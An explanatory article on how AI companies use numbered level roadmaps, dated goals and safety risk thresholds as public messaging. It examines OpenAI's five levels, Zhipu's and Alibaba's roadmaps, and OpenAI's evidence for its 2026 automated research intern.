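# AI companies' level roadmaps and milestone claims as public messaging

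## What is a level roadmap, and what counts as a milestone claim?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often describe their progress using a level roadmap, which is an ordered set of named stages. OpenAI's roadmap runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organization. A milestone claim is a public statement that a company has reached one of its stages or goals, or is about to. OpenAI made one in September 2026, when it announced that it had an "automated research intern." Such statements reach investors, job applicants and lawmakers as well as the general public. People disagree about whether they mainly inform these audiences or mainly help the companies raise money, hire staff and influence policy.

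An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. An agent is an AI system, usually a model with software tools, that acts over many steps toward a goal with limited human direction. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly human or greater ability across most tasks. Nobody has settled on a more exact definition. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) remarked that 100 experts would probably give 100 related but different definitions. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI helping to build more capable AI, which then does the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, defines RSI more strictly, as fully automated AI research and development.

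### Where the numbered levels came from

The best-known precedent is for cars. The engineering standards body SAE International first issued its levels of driving automation in January 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). Each level specifies who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who takes over when the system cannot handle a situation. Under SAE's definitions, the human still does part of the driving at level 2, while the system performs the complete driving task at levels 3 to 5. The levels are descriptive and do not imply an order in which products will reach the market.

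In November 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a similar ladder for general AI, citing the driving levels as their model. A "Competent" system (level 2) does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a level 5 system outperforms everyone. The group placed the ChatGPT of that year at level 1, "Emerging." They did not propose a benchmark, so there was no agreed set of tasks for measuring the percentiles. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google researchers complained of a lack of empirical grounding and offered a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities as a basis for measurement.

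The analogy with cars is limited because an AGI level records how well a system does nearly everything, which would take an enormous test to establish. A driving level records only how one job is divided between the driver and the car, which a manufacturer can state in advance.

### Three kinds of stage

News reports often run together capability stages, dated goals and risk thresholds. These commit a company to very different things.

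**Capability stages** describe what AI can do, in ascending order. The usual example is OpenAI's five levels, which became public through a Bloomberg report in July 2024. Neither Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, nor Axios, in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, reported any safeguard, payment or duty that would follow from reaching a level. Goldman pointed out that the scale did not include AGI, which did matter to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Readers who learned that the company was close to level 2 still could not tell how close it was to AGI. Axios doubted that the new terms helped much, since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI itself.

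**Dated goals** are capabilities that a company says it will have by a stated time. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. By its definition, a "research intern" is a system that can do clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, and some of these tasks would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days.

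When the date set for such a goal arrives, the company is expected to say whether it met the goal, but it has no other obligation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps a list of similar goals for its own safety work. Anthropic (2026) described them as public, nonbinding goals against which it openly grades its own progress.

**Risk thresholds** are capability levels in a safety policy that should trigger safeguards when a model reaches them. Anthropic based the first version of its policy, in September 2023, on if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain capability, such as giving real help with dangerous weapons, the company would introduce a stricter set of protections. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name that Morris and colleagues traced to the biosafety levels of laboratories. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for some models in May 2025, the protections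 included filters on model inputs and outputs to block content related to chemical and biological weapons. "ASL-3" therefore describes protections, though a newcomer could easily mistake it for a grade of intelligence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies the levels only to protections for existing models.

OpenAI's policy has two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. "High" means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At this level, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing the model and suitable security while developing it. "Critical" means that a model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. At this level, safeguards must be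 in place even during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate ones.

OpenAI's handling of an upcoming model, Astra, shows how a threshold can trigger action. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, its first model with that designation.

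These steps measurably restricted OpenAI's work, though more narrowly than the word "halt" suggests. By OpenAI's figures, computing power used by Astra-class models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2% in the week after August 7. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The threshold changed what OpenAI could do with one model, but total computing in those workloads stayed roughly the same.

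The three headings get confused because one capability can appear under all of them. AI that helps with research is a stage on OpenAI's scale ("Innovators," AI that can aid in invention) and the subject of its dated goals for 2026 and 2028. It also has a risk threshold. A model reaches "High" in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A company could meet the intern goal without meeting the threshold, or the reverse, because the goal concerns the tasks a system can finish under direction, while the threshold concerns how much the system adds to researchers' work. Only meeting the threshold requires the company to tighten security.

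### Five parts of a checkable claim

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, announces, "We have reached Level 3. Our AI now does the work of a junior accountant." To check this, an outsider would need a definition of Level 3 fixed beforehand, a named system, a test, a judge and a date.

A company needs to define a milestone before it sees its results, because familiar terms can mean very different things. Morris and colleagues showed this for "AGI" by placing other people's definitions on their own scale of levels. The view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI matched level 1, several academic definitions matched level 2, and OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," came closest to level 4. A company that picks its definition after seeing its results can therefore announce AGI early or late, as it prefers.

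Numerical thresholds leave less room to choose what counts as a milestone, but only if companies use the same ones. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic counts its threshold as met if, among other conditions, overall AI progress runs at double the rate it otherwise would. One of OpenAI's tests for "Critical" self-improvement is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that says "Our AI is now accelerating AI research" could mean either of these, or something much weaker.

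A claim also needs to refer to a particular system. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a case from November 2026 in which Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, the company had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner noted that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. But someone who read only that "Anthropic has met the threshold" would probably picture a model that exists. In Larkfield's case, "our AI" might mean the product on sale or a prototype that no customer has seen.

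The test should state the tasks, the pass mark and the conditions. The conditions include the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, because a model may complete tasks with good tools that it cannot complete without them. Testing is hard even for a company that has tried to set its levels in advance. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that such levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

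Usually the company itself then decides whether the system passed. When OpenAI announced its research intern, it cited "our measurements." Under OpenAI's safety policy, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

A company can specify a goal in detail and still be the one to judge whether it has met it. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal for "red-teaming," or attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. It aimed to build a method that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for finding ways around its safeguards. It named the comparison it would make and set a target date of January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on October 6, 2026, after a comparison with bounties that ran from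 April to September. The goal was well specified by industry standards, but Anthropic chose it and planned to determine whether it had been met through a report on its own findings. Such a verdict may well be right, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

The deadline and the date of the test both matter. Without a deadline, a company can never be late. Hedged wording has much the same effect. Altman's statement that a research intern was "plausible" by September 2026 would not have been false if that month had passed without one. The test date matters because ratings go out of date quickly. Morris and colleagues based ChatGPT's level 1 rating on the models of September 2023, and ChatGPT has used many models since.

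Larkfield's announcement supplies almost none of this. The right-hand column shows what it could have published instead.

| Part | Larkfield's announcement | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Definition fixed beforehand | "The work of a junior accountant" | Published March 1: closing a small firm's monthly books without human help and with no error above $100 |
| Named system | "Our AI" | The model Lark-4, in the harness that customers receive |
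| Test | None | 50 sets of real books that the model has not seen, with a pass mark of 45 |
| Judge | Larkfield | An outside accounting firm, which picks the books and marks the results |
| Date | "Now" | Deadline December 31; test on December 10, with 47 passes |

The bare announcement might still be true, and Larkfield might have good evidence that it hasn't published. Even the fuller version doesn't justify everything the name suggests. Junior accountants also chase missing receipts, talk to clients and notice when something looks like fraud, and Lark-4 could pass the test without being able to do any of these things. The result would support a claim about monthly books, but whether it supports "Level 3" depends on how much of an accountant's job Larkfield included in its March definition.

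## Which level roadmaps have companies put out, and who saw them first?

OpenAI presented its five levels to employees at an all-hands meeting on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported them two days later, according to PYMNTS. The company had not published the levels itself, but a spokesperson confirmed them. OpenAI planned to share them with investors and others outside the company, according to Bloomberg's story, which TechCentral republished.

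Two versions of the wording circulated that week. One came from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced and Axios relayed. The other was Bloomberg's own, fuller description.

| Level | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can interact with people in conversational language |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
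| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

At Levels 3 and 4, the short wording sets a much lower bar. A program that clicks a button on a website is taking an action, but working for several days without losing track of the task is far harder. "Aiding" in invention could mean checking an inventor's arithmetic, whereas coming up with innovations sounds like inventing. At Level 2, the fuller description sets the lower bar, because it limits "human-level problem-solving" to basic problems. Anyone who announces a level can therefore choose whichever wording better fits the system.

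OpenAI's executives and other senior leaders put the levels together and considered them a work in progress. They planned to collect feedback from employees, investors and the board, and might adjust the levels over time. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) described the scale as OpenAI's latest effort to help people understand its thinking about safety and the future of AI. That may well have been its purpose, but a scale that a company can revise after talking to its investors is not an independent measure of the company's progress.

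OpenAI placed itself at Level 1, close to reaching Level 2. At the same meeting, its leaders demonstrated a research project involving GPT-4. OpenAI thought the project showed new skills that rose to human-like reasoning, according to an unnamed person familiar with the discussion. The spokesperson commented only that the company is always testing new capabilities internally. Employees could judge the Level 2 claim against the demonstration, which outsiders had not seen.

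The statement was probably partly a product preview. Axios noted that, around the same time, Reuters described an OpenAI project named Strawberry that aimed at human-level reasoning. OpenAI released a preview of Strawberry that September as a model called o1.

### How Altman moved OpenAI up the scale

Over the next few months, Sam Altman updated OpenAI's position in front of several audiences. On September 18, 2024, the week after o1's release, he spoke at an event that Fortune (2024) identified as the phone company T-Mobile's capital markets presentation, where a listed company explains its plans to investors. T-Mobile's investors had a reason to care what o1 could do, because under a new partnership the company would use OpenAI's models to improve customer service, for example by analyzing call transcripts.

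Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reported Altman's view that o1's reasoning was taking OpenAI from Level 1 to the beginning of Level 2. Altman told the audience that this step had taken a while, but that Level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly." He was more modest about o1 itself, comparing it to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Axios summed up the company's message as "lower your expectations," at least for the short term. The roadmap let Altman admit that the product was immature while presenting it as the start of something much bigger.

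By October 1, the claim had moved from "the beginning of Level 2" to Level 2 itself. At DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, chief product officer Kevin Weil asked Altman on stage how close they were to AGI. Altman replied that OpenAI was trying to stop talking about AGI in general, and used levels because the word had become "so overloaded." He named the five levels and said OpenAI had "clearly" reached Level 2 with o1, according to the transcript in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024). He expected to reach Level 3 in the "not distant future." He was less certain about the next leap after agents, AI that could really speed up scientific discovery, but did not expect a long wait for it either.

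This time the audience was mainly developers. Willison (2024), who blogged live from the event in *OpenAI DevDay*, noted that OpenAI had not invited the media. There was no livestream, and Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, advised listeners who wanted better sound to wait a month or two for the official video. For a while, outsiders depended on poor recordings, and the transcripts disagree about what o1 had done to earn Level 2. In Latent Space's transcript, Altman praises o1's "Python tasks," which would make this a claim about programming. The transcript of a video from the same week, *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024), has "cognitive tasks" instead. That version fits better with Altman's next remark, that o1 was "a very smart model."

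Altman named no test under either reading. The video's maker, who had created a reasoning benchmark called Simple Bench, found the supporting evidence mostly anecdotal but did not think the claim outrageous. Several scientists had praised o1's work in their own fields, but o1-preview scored just 7.7% on SciCode, a benchmark of research programming problems. That score does not refute the claim, because Bloomberg's description of Level 2 covered only basic problems. But there was no agreed list of basic problems, so it is hard to see what result would have refuted it.

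The same week, news came of a funding round that valued OpenAI at $157 billion. The investors had presumably decided before DevDay, so the Level 2 statement is unlikely to have influenced them.

Altman made his statement on Level 3 at a product launch. *Live 23rd January '25* (2025), a notice on OpenAI's user forum, invited people to a public livestream about Operator, an agent that controls a web browser. According to GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Altman ended the event by calling Operator the beginning of OpenAI's step into agents, "Level 3 on our tiers." OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) was also cautious, describing the product as a research preview and "one of our first agents." At first, only Pro subscribers in the United States could use it.

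In the demo, Operator took about 50 seconds to find a restaurant table and ask for permission to book it, by which time the table had gone. A presenter warned that Operator would make mistakes and gave its scores on two benchmarks. On OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can navigate a computer's operating system, Operator's underlying model scored 38.1%, against 72.4% for people. On WebArena, which uses common kinds of websites, it scored 58.1%, also below human performance. The demo and scores were much more evidence than Altman had given for Level 2. They supported the short definition of Level 3, since Operator clearly took actions, but not the longer one, which describes an agent that works for several days.

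Altman had suggested yet another reading at DevDay, when he looked forward to agents that could do the equivalent of "multiple days of human effort." That phrase refers to the amount of work, not how long the agent runs, so an agent that finished a week's work in an hour would satisfy it.

### Zhipu's and Alibaba's roadmaps

OpenAI's scale soon had a Chinese counterpart. In December 2024 Zhang Fan, chief operating officer of Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, spoke at a technology conference run by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The event drew more than 1,000 people in person and over 3.2 million online, by the organizer's count. In the edited text that QbitAI (2024) published, Zhang mentioned that OpenAI had released a grading of AGI capabilities and then offered Zhipu's own understanding of the path:

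1. Language. Zhang thought AI was already doing very well here and could more or less pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.
2. Solving complex problems. The example was o1, which Zhang credited with moving AI from quick, intuitive answers to deeper thought.
3. Using tools. Agents at this level can fetch information through other software, or operate a phone, a computer or even a car's screen as a person would.
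4. Self-learning.
5. Surpassing humans. AI would be able to investigate ultimate questions, such as the laws of science and the origin of the world.

Zhipu's first three levels closely match OpenAI's, but the fourth differs. OpenAI's Level 4 is about invention, while Zhipu's is about how an AI keeps improving once people can no longer teach it. Zhang pointed out that models have relied on people to label their data, and that it is unclear who could do this for a machine that had caught up with human intelligence. An AI might help to design a new drug without being able to teach itself anything, so a claim to have reached Level 4 would mean something different from each company.

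Zhang said that language was already going well and that Zhipu was now trying to solve Level 4, with projects named GLM-Zero and GLM-OS, but did not place the company on a single level. Zhipu was still working on Level 4 and had not claimed to achieve it, so the number doesn't mean that Zhipu was ahead of OpenAI, for which Altman had claimed only Level 2 two months earlier.

The talk was mostly about selling AI to businesses, and Zhang opened with the common worry that progress in large models was slowing or had hit a bottleneck. The levels also served as a reassuring reply, since they laid out a numbered path with work under way on the fourth of five steps. Zhang called the path clear, but admitted that Level 5 did not yet have a very clear definition.

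Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group that develops the Qwen models, tied its roadmap even more closely to its business. On September 24, 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented the roadmap in his keynote at Apsara, the company's annual conference in Hangzhou, which began as an event for developers. The roadmap ended at artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence and can improve itself. Wu divided the path into three stages, according to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025).

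In the first stage, the "emergence of intelligence," AI learns from humanity's written knowledge. In the second, "autonomous action," AI uses tools to carry out complex tasks toward goals that people set. Wu called this "the stage we are in today." In the third, "self-iteration," AI would learn directly from raw data about the physical world instead of from human summaries, build its own training infrastructure, and upgrade its own design. Upgrading its own design would be a form of recursive self-improvement, which does not appear by name among OpenAI's five levels.

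OpenAI's placements were about its own systems, but Wu's "we" is ambiguous. It seems to have meant the whole field, since Wu described tool use as something that large models in general had acquired. That reading makes the claim easier to defend but less informative about Alibaba. Wu announced the age of agents while acknowledging that current agents were still at an early stage and mostly handled short, standardized tasks. Altman had paired a similar announcement with a similar caution at the Operator launch.

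Wu then argued that if everyone eventually has dozens or hundreds of agents working around the clock, the world will need enormous computing power, which perhaps only five or six giant cloud platforms will be able to supply. Alibaba intended to be one of them. It was carrying out a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure, with more to follow, and expected its data centers to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. Wu described this investment as helping to "welcome the era of ASI."

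The roadmap therefore helps make the case for the budget, because the more certain the third stage seems, the more sensible it looks to build data centers now. The spending had a schedule, but Wu gave no date for reaching the third stage and no test for whether it had begun.

### OpenAI replaces levels with dates

A month later, in a livestream on October 28, OpenAI (2025) did put dates on its goals: 2026 for the research intern and 2028 for the automated researcher. Altman had already raised the idea at DevDay the year before, when he said that an AI much better than all of OpenAI at AI research would feel like "a new milestone."

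OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, introduced the two dates as internal goals the company was already using to plan its work. People inside OpenAI must therefore have known them first, as with the levels, but this time OpenAI told the public itself.

Pachocki and Altman worded the goals in several ways over two days. Pachocki said interns could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a significant amount of computing power. The system for 2028 would autonomously deliver larger research projects. Later in the same livestream, Altman called an intern-level assistant "plausible." The next day he posted a summary on the social network X. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces it. In that summary, the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models.

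These wordings call for different evidence. An outsider checking Pachocki's would want to know how much faster OpenAI's researchers worked with the system than without it. For Altman's remark in the livestream, showing a system doing an intern's tasks might be enough, even if it saved little time. The post on X implies a minimum amount of hardware, which indicates something about cost but not about skill. Neither Pachocki nor Altman named a test when presenting the goals.

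Both stressed that they might fail. Pachocki said the dates could be quite wrong, and Altman recalled that OpenAI had missed goals "miserably" before. Altman also argued that it was more useful to aim for an automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. He had defended the five levels at DevDay for much the same reason. In just over a year, OpenAI had offered two substitutes for a term it considered too vague, and the second included deadlines.

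The livestream took place on the day OpenAI announced its corporate restructuring and a revised agreement with Microsoft. Stephanie Palazzolo, who covered the event for The Information, said the company had "flooded the zone." Under the new structure, a nonprofit foundation controls a for-profit public benefit corporation and initially owns about 26% of it. Altman said the corporation would work more like a normal company and could attract the resources for a "gigantic infrastructure buildout." OpenAI had already committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over many years on a little more than 30 gigawatts of computing infrastructure.

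Altman said that if the research Pachocki had described succeeded, as he expected, and people wanted to use the results, OpenAI would need much more infrastructure than it had committed to. The company aspired to be able to add a gigawatt every week. In about an hour, a potential investor could hear when the technology might arrive, how much it would cost and which legal structure would help to pay for it. Altman said OpenAI was disclosing the goals because transparency was in the public interest given the possible impact, and the public did gain something it could check. But the choice of day suggests that OpenAI also saw the dates as part of its case for raising money.

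Viewers could submit questions and vote for the ones they liked. Many of those Altman read out were about GPT-4o, an older model some users were attached to, or the limits on adult content. One anonymous viewer did ask when AGI would happen, and Pachocki answered that people would probably look back on these years as the transition period.

Altman named SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, as one of the partners in the buildout. In *CEO Message*, its chief executive, Son (2026), describes AI's progress to shareholders in a similar order, from conversations with ChatGPT, to agents that work day and night toward the goals people give them, to superintelligence. He does not number the steps in that passage. Their order is as close to Alibaba's three stages as to OpenAI's five levels, so it is weak evidence that SoftBank borrowed OpenAI's scale.

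| Roadmap | Stages or goals | Audience and channel | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2024 | Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators, Organizations | Staff meeting, then a Bloomberg story that a spokesperson confirmed | Level 1, close to Level 2. Altman later claimed Level 2 (October 2024) and the beginning of Level 3 (January 2025) |
| Zhipu, December 2024 | Language, complex problems, tool use, self-learning, surpassing humans | Talk at a technology conference, in person and online | No single level; working on Level 4 |
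| Alibaba, September 2025 | Emergence of intelligence, autonomous action, self-iteration | Keynote at its own annual conference | Second stage, apparently for the whole field |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Research intern by September 2026, automated researcher by March 2028 | Internal planning, then a public livestream and a post on X | Neither goal reached |

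## What evidence did OpenAI give for its automated research intern?

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had an automated research intern, meeting the first of its two dated goals. The evidence in the post was mostly about coding agents. OpenAI reported how much its researchers used these agents, what the researchers produced, and how often the agents succeeded.

OpenAI's definition, "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction," is less demanding than the word "intern" might suggest. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that the claim covers only well-defined tasks, directed by a human, that take a few days instead of a few months. The definition also uses "can" without specifying how often the system must succeed. A system that finishes one three-day task in ten would meet it, as would one that finishes nine in ten, though the second would be far more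 useful to a research team.

Of the five parts of a checkable claim, OpenAI fully supplied only the date. It set the September deadline the previous October and reported back on time. It published its definition with the result, after wording the goal in several other ways in 2025. It did not identify a particular model and harness as the intern, and its figures cover whatever agents its staff were using as the tools changed. OpenAI judged the result itself and set no pass mark, so it is unclear what result would have counted as a failure.

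### What agent use measures

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours for each eight-hour day a researcher worked. This is possible because one person can run several agents at once. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked.

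In *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Jungco (2026) warned that this number may sound like three additional researchers for every human one, when it measures only how long agents ran. Fortune (2026) quoted it as one of the "striking details" of how AI was accelerating OpenAI's research, and OpenAI repeated it in an essay about what businesses can gain from AI.

Hypothetical cases show why running time is a poor guide to research output. In each one, agents run for a total of 25 hours during one researcher's day.

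| What the agents do | What the researcher saves |
|---|---|
| Three agents each watch a training run for about eight hours | 1 hour: the researcher would have checked each run four times, for five minutes at a time |
| Five agents each spend five hours on the same repair, and one succeeds | 2 hours: the repair would have taken three hours, but comparing the attempts takes one |
| Ten agents each finish a different task in two and a half hours | 15 hours: each task would have taken two hours, but checking each result takes half an hour |

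All three cases count as 3.1 agent-workdays. If a faster model finished the ten tasks in half the time, the figure would drop to about 1.6, even though the researcher would get just as much done.

OpenAI's follow-up report of November 18, *The jagged frontier*, listed agent usage under "Inputs," separately from outputs such as code, experiments and scores on a capability index. Average agent running time had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher by October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

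OpenAI also measured agent use in dollars, based on the API prices it charges outside developers rather than its actual cost. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of inference (running trained models) a day. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day, and a fairly small group of heavy users probably accounted for much of the total.

These sums show that agents had become an everyday tool and that OpenAI was willing to devote a lot of computing power to them, but not how much work the agents finished. By October the median had risen to $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile to $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that the increase could reflect a shift to more expensive models and changes in the models and harnesses, as well as more activity. The rise is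 consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

The amount of text that agents produce has the same weakness. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), an earlier OpenAI study, found that the company's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (small chunks of text) in June 2026 as in November 2025, but the number of discoveries presumably did not grow as much.

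Even when agents do save researchers time, AI progress speeds up by less. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains this with a simple model in which AI improves through larger training runs and better methods. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If labor and computing power matter equally, and computing power for experiments stays fixed, the rate of finding new methods grows with the square root of labor, so four times as much labor only doubles the rate.

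If every agent-workday were as good as a human one, which is a very generous assumption, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human labor, and its methods would improve about twice as fast. On Cotra's rough assumptions about how much larger training runs contribute, overall AI progress would be about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Cotra used the model in the other direction, arguing that a company whose overall progress had doubled in speed must have sped up its researchers far more, perhaps tenfold.

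### Code, experiments and calls for help

OpenAI also reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. That count is closer to research output than running time is, because a new method normally has to work in experiments before it goes into a model. But OpenAI acknowledged that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The count also doesn't distinguish well-designed experiments from badly designed ones.

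Faster coding speeds up only part of a researcher's job. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and agents make that half instantaneous, their output can at most double, because the other half takes as long as before. OpenAI similarly said that as research is automated, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

Planning seems to be one of those tasks. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's taxonomy of AI research, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analyzing, to communicating the results. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of the tokens. That measure probably understates planning somewhat, since a decision to drop a project takes a sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines.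 Still, OpenAI said people continued to set priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the agents' role was much more like an intern's than a lead researcher's.

Some of the more persuasive evidence was anecdotal. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments saw attendance decline in 2026, and one stopped holding them. The number of posts also fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel to which the posts had moved. Researchers apparently found the agents good enough to ask instead of colleagues. This suggests that agents are useful for troubleshooting, but it is weak evidence that they can finish a three-day project.

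For the November report, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the agents. The Rundown AI reported that the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. Surveys like this are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had criticized a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. OpenAI's survey also asked about a hypothetical trade, not one that respondents had to make.

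OpenAI's interviews with researchers gave more mixed evidence. The researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment. They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, agents were starting to contribute ideas as well as labor.

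### Success rates by task length

Success rates are the most relevant evidence, because the definition is about carrying out tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped these tasks by how long a person would probably have needed for each. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several task lengths.

OpenAI could include only tasks for which it found a clear outcome, and these may be easier than the rest. Over the last six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim, since the definition includes human direction, but it affects how much time the agents saved. A count of interventions also doesn't show whether each one was a one-line hint or an hour spent fixing the agent's work.

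OpenAI offered the least evidence for multi-day work, which most clearly separates the promised intern from an ordinary coding assistant. A few days of skilled work is at least about 16 hours, but the longest tasks discussed in OpenAI's text would take a person four to eight hours. Its agents may well have finished multi-day tasks, but readers cannot tell from the text how often they succeeded or how much help they had.

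The November report used a stricter measure, success without human intervention. On tasks of two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI had updated its method, so these rates are not directly comparable with September's. It warned that researchers might have changed which tasks they gave to agents, according to EconoTimes.

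That warning matters because success rates varied widely by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code for running and serving models. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they moved to 80% monitoring, it would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, paired the reported rates with OpenAI's remark that humans are "still central to AI development."

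By October, agents working without help could finish about a third of the tasks that would take a person most of a day. A manager could reasonably call such an agent an intern, although one that needs much closer supervision on some tasks than on others.

### OpenAI as its own judge

Gear Live objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and announced its own grade. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* had earlier raised much the same objection to the study by Johnston and colleagues, because every number in it came from OpenAI, which sells Codex. OpenAI had also announced the deadline publicly, so missing it could have hurt its reputation.

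In OpenAI's defense, it published details that a company interested only in promotion would have had little reason to include. It released an appendix on its methods and disclosed how often people had to intervene, how little planning the agents did, and how much its computing power had grown. It called its measurements preliminary and wrote that the overall pace of progress probably would not keep up with them. The November report added the 25% success rate and the complaints about slop.

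The disclosures are good evidence that OpenAI was not hiding the agents' weaknesses, but they do less to show that it reached its goal. The appendix defines "researcher" as anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, but readers cannot inspect the tasks or rerun the classifier. Because OpenAI had set no pass mark, none of the unflattering figures could count against its claim. The measurements are therefore more informative than the announcement that the goal had been reached.

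### Google DeepMind's steadier picture

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

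DeepMind judged acceleration by how fast its models were improving rather than by its AI-written code, and it found little change. OpenAI's September evidence mostly measured activity, so it doesn't rule out that OpenAI's agents were also very busy without changing the pace of improvement much.

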